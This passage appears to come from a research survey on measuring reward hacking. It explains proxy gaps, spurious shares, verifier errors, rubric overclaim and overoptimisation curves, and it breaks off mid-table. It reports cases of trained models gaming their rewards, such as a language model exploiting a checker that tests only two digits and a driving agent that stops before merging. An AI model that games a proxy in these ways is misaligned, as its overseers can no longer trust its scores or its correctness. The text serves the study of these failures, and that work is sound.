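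Once the proxy and true rewards are on the same scale, three quantities describe how far they diverge. Let π₀ be the reference policy and π the trained one.

proxy gap: g(π) = J_proxy(π) − J_true(π)

baseline-adjusted gap: g(π) − g(π₀) = proxy gain − true gain

spurious share: 1 − (true gain ÷ proxy gain)

The spurious share is the adjusted gap divided by the proxy gain. It is 0 when the true reward rises as much as the proxy and 1 when the true reward does not change. A share above 1 means the true reward fell while the proxy rose, which is the update-level definition of reward hacking. A negative share means the true reward rose more than the proxy.

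Wahi recommends reporting the adjusted gap so that readers can tell errors that existed at the start from those that optimisation amplified. The same paper illustrates the difference with a small numerical model. A policy chooses among five outputs with known true rewards, and an optimiser shifts the probabilities to raise the proxy. The optimiser's freedom is limited so that the process resembles rewriting a prompt. Proxy A overrates two poor outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. Proxy B gives a score of 0.90 to a worthless output that the starting policy produces half the time.

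| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, starting → optimised | 0.309 → 0.603 | 0.309 → 0.042 |
| Proxy reward, starting → optimised | 0.300 → 0.792 | 0.751 → 0.870 |
| Proxy gap after optimisation | 0.189 | 0.828 |
| Baseline-adjusted gap | 0.197 | 0.386 |
| Spurious share | 40% | about 320% |

More than half of proxy B's final gap existed before any optimisation. B looks about four times as bad as A by the plain gap, twice as bad by the adjusted gap and eight times as bad by the spurious share. Most importantly, optimising A nearly doubled the true reward while optimising B eliminated most of it, which none of these ratios shows.

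A study has to report both rewards, because different results can produce the same summary of their difference. An adjusted gap of 0.2 could come from a proxy gain of 0.5 with a true gain of 0.3, or from a proxy gain of 0.05 with a true loss of 0.15. A spurious share of 50% could come from a large improvement that the proxy exaggerated or from a change too small to matter.

The share is also unstable when the proxy gain is small, because the proxy gain is its denominator. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* includes a policy trained mainly to solve the game. Its average proxy reward rose from 0.390 to 0.396 and its true reward rose from 0.245 to 0.256, so its spurious share is −83%. If the proxy reward had risen by another 0.005, the share would have been 0.

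The formula can mislead when the proxy gain is negative. In the last of the testbed's seven attempts to train a hacker with reinforcement learning, the average proxy reward fell from 0.407 to 0.403 and the true reward fell from 0.297 to 0.278. The formula gives −375%, which looks like a large genuine improvement even though both rewards fell. The share is worth calculating only when the proxy gain is positive and clearly larger than its measurement error.

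### A worked case from Wordle

One of the testbed's imitation-trained hackers solved more words than its starting policy but took longer to solve them. Its average proxy reward rose from 0.390 to 0.527. This gain of 0.137 is large enough for the calculation.

The true reward fell from 0.245 to 0.207 while the proxy reward rose by 0.137, so the proxy gap grew from 0.145 to 0.320, an adjusted gap of 0.175. The spurious share of the proxy gain is 1 − (−0.038 ÷ 0.137), or 128%. The share exceeds 100% because all of the proxy gain was spurious and the true reward also fell.

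Counting only the share of words solved gives a spurious share of 16%, which changes the verdict from hacking to mostly honest improvement.

| True reward | Starting | Trained | Gain | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded by speed | 0.245 | 0.207 | −0.038 | 128% |
| Share of words solved | 0.530 | 0.645 | +0.115 | 16% |

The averages also show that the loss came from slower play. If an unsolved word earns nothing, the starting policy earned 0.46 per solved word and the trained policy earned 0.32. Solving more words at the old speed would have raised the true reward to about 0.30, but slower play reduced that by about 0.09.

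Both percentages depend on an uncalibrated scale. All three measures run from 0 to 1, but a tenth of a point of tile reward need not be worth a tenth of a point of speed. Doubling the unit of the graded reward changes the 128% to 155%, and halving the unit of the solve rate changes the 16% to 58%. A share above 100% stays above 100% under any such change, because the update-level definition does not depend on units. Without a common scale, the experimenter can still say that the policy hacked its proxy, but not by how much.

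An average also hides how the reward changed on individual words. The trained policy earned a higher proxy reward on 83% of the words, but its true reward was lower on 35% of them, the same on 29% and higher on about 36%. A count of the words on which each policy had the higher true reward would have shown a rough tie. The average true reward fell because the losses were larger than the gains.

### When the proxy is the true reward plus noise

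We should expect the true reward to rise less than the proxy reward even when the proxy has no particular loophole. Suppose an output has true reward X and the proxy adds an unrelated random error Z, giving a proxy score of X + Z. Selecting outputs with high scores favors both better outputs and errors that happen to raise the score. Gao and colleagues calculate how much of the gain comes from each when X and Z are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped).

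The derivation is short. The covariance of X with the proxy score is Var(X), because the error is unrelated to X. The variance of the proxy score is Var(X) + Var(Z). The straight line that best predicts true reward from proxy score therefore has the slope

b = Var(X) ÷ (Var(X) + Var(Z))

What remains of X after subtracting this line has no correlation with the proxy score. For normal distributions, no correlation implies independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score, including very high ones. If optimisation favours outputs purely by their proxy score, averaging over the chosen outputs gives

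expected true gain = b × proxy gain

With Var(X) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.5, b is two-thirds. A proxy gain of 1.5 is then made up of 1.0 of real gain and 0.5 of luck, so one-third of it is spurious. This share does not depend on how far optimisation has gone, so it is still one-third when the proxy has risen by 10.

In this model, the slope b is positive whenever outputs differ in quality, so more proxy reward always brings more true reward on average. The model therefore cannot produce the pattern Gao and colleagues saw, in which gold scores rose and then fell. They concluded that either the errors in their proxies had a different distribution or something other than noise caused the fall.

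Under the noise model, an individual output can still have a higher proxy score but a lower gold score than another. Gao and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With ordinary noise, gains outweigh such reversals across many prompts.

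If the noise has a different distribution, choosing the highest-scoring output from a larger sample can even lower the average quality of the output chosen. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy is perfect except for a bug that adds 10 points to one output in a thousand, at random. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average quality of about 2.3. Among 1,000 outputs, the bug usually affects at least one, which then scores highest regardless of its quality, so the average drops to about 1.4.

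This kind of damage is limited because, when the error is independent of quality, better outputs are still more likely to reach any given score. A selection rule that always favours higher scores therefore cannot push average quality below where it started, whatever the distribution of the error. A policy can end up worse than the starting policy only if the proxy's errors are related to quality, for example if the proxy rewards padding that makes a summary worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to errors on outputs unlike those the proxy had learned from. They mention that other models trained in the same setting had learned to write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

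The noise model still provides a useful baseline. Before training, an experimenter can score a sample of the starting policy's outputs with both rewards and estimate b. The estimate should compare responses to the same prompt, because a policy cannot raise its score by choosing easier prompts. If b is two-thirds and the proxy later rises by 1.5, the expected true gain is about 1.0. If the true gain is only 0.4, the proxy gain consists of 0.4 of real improvement, 0.5 that ordinary noise would explain and 0.6 that it would not. That 0.6 is the best evidence that the policy has found something to exploit.

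Recalibrating the proxy changes the spurious share. In this idealised case, if the differences between scores are modest, the multiplier that best fits a noisy proxy to the gold model's soft labels is close to b. Applying it would shrink the proxy gain from 1.5 to roughly 1.0 and remove the part of the gap due to noise. For the same run, a study that doesn't recalibrate could therefore report a spurious share of a third and one that does could report almost zero, and both would be correct on their own scales.

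### Pass/fail rewards

Automatic checkers that accept or reject each answer remove most of the trouble with units, because both rewards are then fractions of outputs. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, a model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle but can also edit the puzzle file and the file that tests its solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right, which a program can check exactly. An answer is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

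Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe such rewards with two numbers. The acceptance rate p is the fraction of answers that the checker accepts. The hacked share q is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, these determine everything else:

correct answers = p(1 − q)

wrongly accepted answers = pq

The average proxy reward is p and the average true reward is p(1 − q), so the proxy gap is pq. The table shows a policy whose acceptance rate rises from 0.40 to 0.70, for two possible values of the hacked share after training.

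| | Before training | After, hacked share 0.30 | After, hacked share 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (p) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hacked share (q) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Correct | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Wrongly accepted | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Spurious share of the gain | – | 57% | 103% |

With a final hacked share of 0.30, correctness improves by 0.13, and wrong acceptances make up the other 0.17 of the 0.30 gain. The spurious share is therefore 57%, which is easy to confuse with the hacked share of 30%. The hacked share is a fraction of all the trained policy's accepted answers, most of which are right, while the spurious share is a fraction of only the gain from training.

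With a final hacked share of 0.50, correctness falls slightly even though the checker accepts many more answers. Acceptance rose by a factor of 1.75, so correctness falls if the honest fraction of accepted answers drops from 0.90 to below 0.90/1.75 ≈ 0.514. This happens when the hacked share exceeds about 0.49.

Moya and colleagues state the same condition for a policy that changes continuously. Write p′ and q′ for the rates at which acceptance and the hacked share are changing. Correctness changes at the rate (1 − q)p′ − pq′, so it falls while reward rises when

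pq′ > (1 − q)p′

The left side of the inequality is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. They prove that a training run contains two policies, the later with higher reward but lower correctness than the earlier, exactly when this inequality holds at some moment between them. The proof assumes that training takes infinitely small steps and has no random error.

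They also ask what makes the hacked share grow in the first place. Sort all answers into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which a change to the network's weights raises the log of that group's probability fastest. In the same idealised setting, the hacked share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also make hacks more likely than correct answers. They call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and for given directions it increases with q, because more common hacks earn more of the reward that drives learning. Growth in the hacked share can therefore cause further growth.

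The simplest policy has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with an independent weight. The leakage term is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q. These terms oppose each other, so the hacked share grows only if q is above one-half. Whichever accepted answer is more common at the start therefore displaces the other. Neural networks share weights across many answers, which can raise or lower this threshold.

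In small simulated tasks, Moya and colleagues started policies with hacked shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. As reward rose, the policy that started at 0.1 became more accurate, the one at 0.3 improved and then declined, and the one at 0.5 declined throughout. The hacked share grew from 0.3 even though 0.3 is below one-half, so leakage must have restrained it less than it does with independent weights.

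They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. Its task was to replace digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits. The researchers first trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, for a hacked share of about 98%. The researchers had built both the loophole and a large initial supply of hacks into the experiment, so this result confirms the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it operates elsewhere.

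Moya and colleagues prove that q cannot in general be calculated from the checker's own records, so somebody must check a sample of accepted answers. The split also depends on the checker never rejecting a correct answer. If it sometimes does, the proxy gap equals wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections, and the two can cancel. For example, a checker that wrongly accepts 10% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 10% has a gap of zero.

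When the underlying tests give partial credit, the hacked share also depends on the experimenter's choice of cutoffs. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* counts an answer as a hack if it passes at least 80% of the proxy tests but under 10% of the more complete gold tests. An answer that passes the proxy tests and between 10% and 80% of the gold tests counts as "narrow-honest". By the end of training, 86% of answers passed the proxy tests, 12% passed the gold tests and about 65% were hacks. If both pass rates use the 80% cutoff and every answer that passes the gold tests also passes the proxy tests, the hacked share of answers that pass the proxy tests is 76% when only hacks are counted and 86% when narrow-honest answers are also counted as wrong.

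### Rubrics and the overclaim fraction

The same calculation can be applied to the individual criteria of a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same responses. They define the overclaim fraction as the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied and the gold judge rejects. Underclaim is the share that the training judge rejects and the gold judge marks as satisfied.

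After 600 training steps, both judges graded 7,608 medical criteria for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their verdicts divide as follows:

| | Gold judge accepts | Gold judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge accepts | 46.2% | 41.5% (overclaim) | 87.7% |
| Training judge rejects | 2.5% (underclaim) | 9.8% | 12.3% |
| Total | 48.7% | 51.3% | 100% |

The gap between the judges is 87.7 − 48.7 = 39.0 points, which is the overclaim minus the underclaim. Nearly all of the disagreement runs in one direction, so the two barely cancel. The overclaim fraction is a share of all criteria. Dividing it by the fraction of criteria that the training judge accepted gives the equivalent of the hacked share, which is 47%.

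Splitting the total this way can reveal differences between models that the proxy score doesn't show. Yang and colleagues trained a second model, randomly removing about half of each rubric's criteria at every step so that no shortcut was reliably rewarded. The training judge accepted 87.1% of the criteria for this model, almost the same as for the first. But overclaim fell to 37.9%, and the gold judge accepted 52.3%.

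Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the gap, because the gold judge is not ground truth either. A gold judge that scores every response 10 points too low adds 10 points to the gap at every stage of training. A constant bias cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy rises, so they treat only that divergence as evidence of hacking. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the gold judge's bias changes as the policy's style changes.

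Besides constant biases, changes in answer quality are a reason to be cautious about the size of the gap between proxy and true reward. Suppose that a training judge credits every satisfied criterion and 40% of the unsatisfied ones. A policy that truly satisfies 30% of the criteria scores 58%, and one that satisfies 50% scores 70%. The true reward has risen by 20 points and the proxy by 12, so the gap shrinks and the spurious share is −67%. This happens because better answers leave the judge fewer unsatisfied criteria to credit wrongly, not because the judge has improved. In a real run, this effect could partly offset a growing exploit and make the gap look stable. Comparing the judge's error rate on unsatisfied criteria before and after training would reveal the exploit.

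### Why a gap is not the same as harm

Subtracting the baseline removes a harmless constant offset. If both policies answer the same prompts, it also removes any bonus that depends only on the prompt, such as extra points for every response to an easy question. But some of the remaining errors are also harmless, and a few are useful.

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward grows, instead of by their size.

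| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best output | Harmful, because it can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad output that is common at the start gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall on it |
| An output gets a wrong score that is below the starting policy's average | Usually benign, unless it is the best output |
| An output that the starting policy almost never produces gets a wrong score | Benign |
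| A mediocre output that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial |

The reasoning comes from the rule by which training shifts probability. In the simplest case, where outputs have no features in common, the learning algorithm raises an output's logit (the number that the policy converts into a probability) at the rate

probability of the output × (its proxy reward − the current average proxy reward)

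An output with a below-average score becomes less likely, so it matters little how far below average the score is. The probability of a rare output barely changes at first, whatever its score. A common output with a mediocre score can therefore gain more probability than a rare output with an excellent score.

Shang and colleagues simulated policies with a best output worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and the rest worth −1. If the starting probabilities are, for example, 1%, 19% and 80%, the average reward is −0.638. When training uses the true reward, the mediocre output's logit grows at 0.19 × 1.438 = 0.273 and the best output's at 0.01 × 1.638 = 0.016, about 17 times more slowly. The policy concentrates on the mediocre output and can take a very long time to move away from it. If a faulty proxy gives the mediocre output −1, that output's logit falls slightly from the start and the policy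 moves directly towards the best one.

The measures in this section would rank the two rewards in this case in the wrong order. Training on the true reward has a gap of zero at every step, including the long period when the policy is stuck. With the faulty proxy, the average proxy reward rises from −0.98 to nearly 1 and the true reward from −0.638 to nearly 1, so 17% of the proxy gain is spurious, although the error that produced it also made training fast.

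The same theory predicts when partial credit will backfire. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. The true reward was 1 for following both and 0 otherwise, while one proxy gave 0.5 for each. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that one. A model that always follows the easy instruction and never the hard one has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0. When the two were about equally easy, partial credit generally worked well. But halfway through such a run, a model that follows each instruction half the time, independently, has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.25. If both rewards started near zero, 50% of the proxy gain is spurious even though training is going well.

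Counting a reward model's errors before training cannot replace measuring the gains. The usual test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the fraction of comparisons in which it scores the better response higher. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and checked whether this accuracy predicted the rise in true reward, using another reward model as the gold standard. They also tried versions of the measure that don't penalize errors that are harmless under their theory. These versions usually predicted the rise better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

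## Following both rewards as optimisation continues

The proxy gap and the spurious share compare two policies, usually the ones at the start and end of training, so they don't show how the rewards changed in between. For example, a run might end with the true reward 1.1 points above its starting value. If the true reward was still rising, more training would have helped. If it had peaked at 1.3 points much earlier and then fallen, stopping at the peak would have been better.

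To tell them apart, researchers save copies of the policy (checkpoints) during training, run each one on the same held-out prompts, and score every output with both rewards. Plotting the average of each reward gives two curves, which both start at zero if the researchers have recentred the rewards on the starting policy. The horizontal axis should show how much optimisation each checkpoint has undergone, which researchers can measure in several ways.

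### Steps, divergence or proxy score

Training steps take no extra work to record, and an engineer needs to know them to decide when to stop a run. But changing the learning rate or batch size changes how far the policy moves in one step, so reward curves from runs with different settings can't be compared directly by step.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀,

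KL = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y from π

If the starting policy gave a certain answer 1% of the time and the trained policy always gives it, the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. For a language model, researchers estimate it by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities for them. KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues plotted their results against its square root, d. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

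For any one method of optimisation, KL gave Gao and colleagues clean, consistent curves. But it is a poor way to compare methods, because a policy can diverge in ways that don't affect reward. Suppose a policy chooses between "but" and "however" with equal probability in 50 places in a long answer. If training makes it always choose "but", the divergence is 50 × log 2, or about 35 nats, and the answer is no better or worse. A small, well-aimed change can affect reward far more with much less divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. So if the gold score peaks at 6 nats for one method and at 20 for another, that is no evidence that the second is safer.

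The proxy score is a better axis for comparing methods because both methods optimise it. On this axis, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning had the larger proxy gap at first and later reached a higher gold peak. However, two different proxies need a common scale before they can be plotted on the same axis. Once a proxy saturates, the checkpoints cluster at one point on the chart even if the policy is still changing.

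### Best-of-n as a cheap probe

With best-of-n sampling, the natural axis for plotting both rewards is n, the number of responses sampled per prompt. This method involves no training, so an experimenter can use it to examine a proxy before paying for a reinforcement learning run.

The divergence follows from n alone. Rank everything the starting policy might write by proxy score, and let u be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single output is equally likely to fall anywhere, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, so

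KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Gao and colleagues estimated the whole curve from a single pool of responses by averaging over every possible subset of the pool instead of drawing subsets at random. With four responses and n = 2, there are six pairs. The response with the highest proxy score is selected from three of them, the second from two, the third from one and the last from none. The estimated gold score for n = 2 is therefore the average of the four gold scores with weights 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0.

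The standard formula for KL assumes that no two outputs tie, which is reasonable for long responses but not for short ones. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper bound that accounts for each output's initial probability. For a policy that gives only two answers, each equally often, the bound stays below log 2 (0.69 nats) for any n, while the standard formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10.

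Best-of-n also covers only the early part of the KL range that reinforcement learning can reach. KL grows with the logarithm of n, so reaching 20 nats would require about 1.3 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-n can expose errors on outputs that the starting policy occasionally writes, but it provides little evidence about outputs that only a trained policy would produce.

### The two fitted curves

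Gao and colleagues looked for simple formulas that would fit the gold score in all their runs. They settled on one for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and fitted to the data separately for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it bends back down. The second formula fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. The alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted worse or needed an extra coefficient.

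Both peaks come from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n,

a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/2b

Putting this back into the formula gives a peak score of a²/4b. (Gao and colleagues label a/2b as the maximum score in one caption, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning,

a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the peak score is b times that distance.

As an example, take invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples, and the gold score there is 1.25. At 60,000 samples it has slipped to 1.16. For reinforcement learning, take a = 0.75 and b = 0.3. The peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or 20 nats, with a score of 1.34. The rest of this curve looks like this:

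| KL (nats) | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0 | 1.14 | 1.34 | 1.15 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

The scores at 5 and 50 nats are almost the same, although the policy is improving at 5 nats and getting worse at 50.

Small errors in the coefficients can move the peak a long way. If b were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the peak would move from 20 nats to 55. An experimenter who extrapolates the peak from the early part of a run therefore has only a rough guess. The exact location matters less because the top of the curve is broad. In the example, the gold score stays within about 5% of its maximum from 10 nats to 36.

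Gao and colleagues suggest a meaning for each coefficient. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line does not predict it well. They attribute the difference between the proxy score's slope and a to ordinary noise in the proxy, and b mostly to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar outputs. Consistent with this, b fell smoothly as they made the proxy larger. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same value of a for all proxy sizes.

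### How well the 2022 results held up

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well in an experiment up to n = 60,000. This sixtyfold increase in n extends the curve by only 30% in terms of d, so the test is less severe than it may seem. They also tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to low divergences and extrapolating to higher ones, but they had not chosen its form in advance.

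Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It made the policy settle at a smaller divergence without changing the gold score at any given divergence. It also raised the proxy score at each divergence, which widened the proxy gap. They warn that this finding may be especially sensitive to training settings, but it fits the summarisation experiment by Ackermann and colleagues. In that experiment, relaxing the penalty alone improved the gold score, presumably because the penalty had stopped the policy short of its peak gold score.

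A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same size. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, and all these results come from one family of models and one set of prompts.

The first major follow-up studied direct alignment methods, which have no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). These methods train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A setting controls how far the policy may drift from where it began. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisers of 1, 2.8 and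 6.9 billion parameters with three such methods and seven drift settings. GPT-4 served as the gold judge, comparing each summary with a human-written one.

With all three methods, performance again rose and then fell. When the constraint on drift was loose, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. In direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy also means a weaker proxy. This may explain why the smallest models overoptimised almost at once, which seems to contradict the 2022 finding about policy size.

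Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support using d as the axis but don't show that the logarithm belongs in the formula. Each win rate also comes from only 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish curves that differ slightly.

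### Retraining the proxy between rounds

One remedy for overoptimisation is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and train a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances from successive rounds add up, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k. Using two rounds instead of one would add 0.69·b·d, a third round another 0.41·b·d, and a fourth another 0.29·b·d.

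In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies 70 million and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the answers, and they trained a new proxy and then a new policy. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds, far more than is usual in this field.

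The distance between the proxy and gold curves shrank with each round, though some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once KL passed about 200 nats and ended below zero. By the fourth round, the policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high divergence. The improvements levelled off after about three rounds. Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample of fixed size. (Each round's proxy has its own scale, so comparing proxy scores across rounds requires rescoring the same policy with each proxy.)

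These results don't directly test the prediction, because the most reliable procedure reset the policy to its original state at the start of each round. When Wolf and colleagues let the policy continue from where the last round ended, as the formula assumes, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. But their rounds were long enough to pass the peak, and shorter ones might have gone better.

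They also point out that comparing only the averages can miss a mismatch between the two rewards. After giving the proxy and gold scores the same mean and spread, they compared the full distributions, which diverged again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first. The average scores can therefore stay close even when the proxy misjudges the outputs with the most extreme scores, which influence training the most.

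### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one from a simplified model in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). In this model, each possible response has a quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt.

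Two limits apply to the gain in true reward. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log m) above average, and a policy with a KL budget of K can pick out roughly the best of e^K responses. That gives at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. Together,

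gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Divergence beyond about log(pM) therefore brings no further benefit. If p is 1%, then with 10,000 comparisons the useful divergence is about 5.3 nats and the gain is at most 3.3σ. With 100,000 comparisons, these become 7.6 nats and 3.9σ, so ten times as much data raises the maximum gain by a fifth.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses on each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score on each curve. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results for this proxy therefore give little basis for choosing between the two logarithmic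 forms. With randomness added to the labels, log M fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better.

This supports the claim that the peak rises very slowly with more data. It supports the stopping rule less strongly, because the fits concern the height of the peak and not the divergence at which it occurs. The value of p is also unknown for real prompts. The theory explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. Its proof that policies can come close to the ceiling uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected quality given the data. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward, so the decline that Gao and colleagues captured with b must come from the ways a trained network falls short of that ideal. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or use human labels, and they name both as next steps.

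### Sudden drops in more capable agents

The curves so far bend gradually, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases outside language modelling where the true reward fell suddenly. They built four environments with nine hand-designed proxies, then varied the agent's capability by changing its network size, its training time, the precision of its actions and the accuracy of its observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward dropped with five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four of them.

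In one environment, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward is based on the average commute time, and the proxy on the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged, because merging slows the many cars already on the highway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

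The horizontal axis here is capability, and each point represents a separately trained agent. An experimenter who tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of the problem, and no smooth formula fitted to their results would have predicted it. Gao and colleagues caution that their own formulas may also break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

### Measuring the drop and stopping before it

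Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how common such declines are. They rescaled the true reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. They defined the normalised drop height as the highest true reward at any level of optimisation minus the true reward at full optimisation. A drop height of 0.2 means training past the peak lost a fifth of the possible range.

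They calculated this for small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments, and made proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they mixed the rewards and does not estimate how often this happens with proxies that people design or learn. The results do show that the true reward can rise and then fall without a language model or a neural network.

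They explain this geometrically, treating each policy as a point in space whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as the two directions are less than 90° apart. Eventually the policy hits a face of the solid and has to slide along it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

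The same picture gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the angle between the true and proxy reward directions is at most θ, and the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy direction. The true reward could be falling if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy's rate of increase per unit of distance, as a fraction of the maximum possible rate, the experimenter should stop once that fraction falls below sin θ. If θ is 30°, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half the maximum rate.

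In their experiments the rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to prevent a drop in every possible true reward within the angle θ, and most of those would have kept rising. It also requires a trustworthy value for θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating one from expert judgements, but if the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. An experimenter who can measure the true reward at each checkpoint can simply keep the checkpoint where it was highest.

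### Reading the curves

Three numbers summarise a true reward curve that rises and then falls. In the invented reinforcement learning example, the true reward peaks at 1.34, the divergence at the peak is 20 nats, and the loss from the peak to the end of the run at 100 nats is 0.75, or 56% of the best gain. The peak reward measures how far optimising the proxy can raise the true reward. The divergence at the peak is useful for comparing proxies under the same training method, where a later peak usually means a more robust proxy. The final loss depends on when the experimenter stopped, so it is hard to interpret without the final divergence.

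When many checkpoints are scored with noisy measurements, the highest score tends to be partly luck, so it is safer to choose the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure its true reward on another. Averaging several runs can also mislead, because sudden drops at different times look like a gentle decline once averaged. Plotting each run separately avoids this.

Many curves show no decline at all, and the reasons differ:

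| True reward | KL | Likely explanation |
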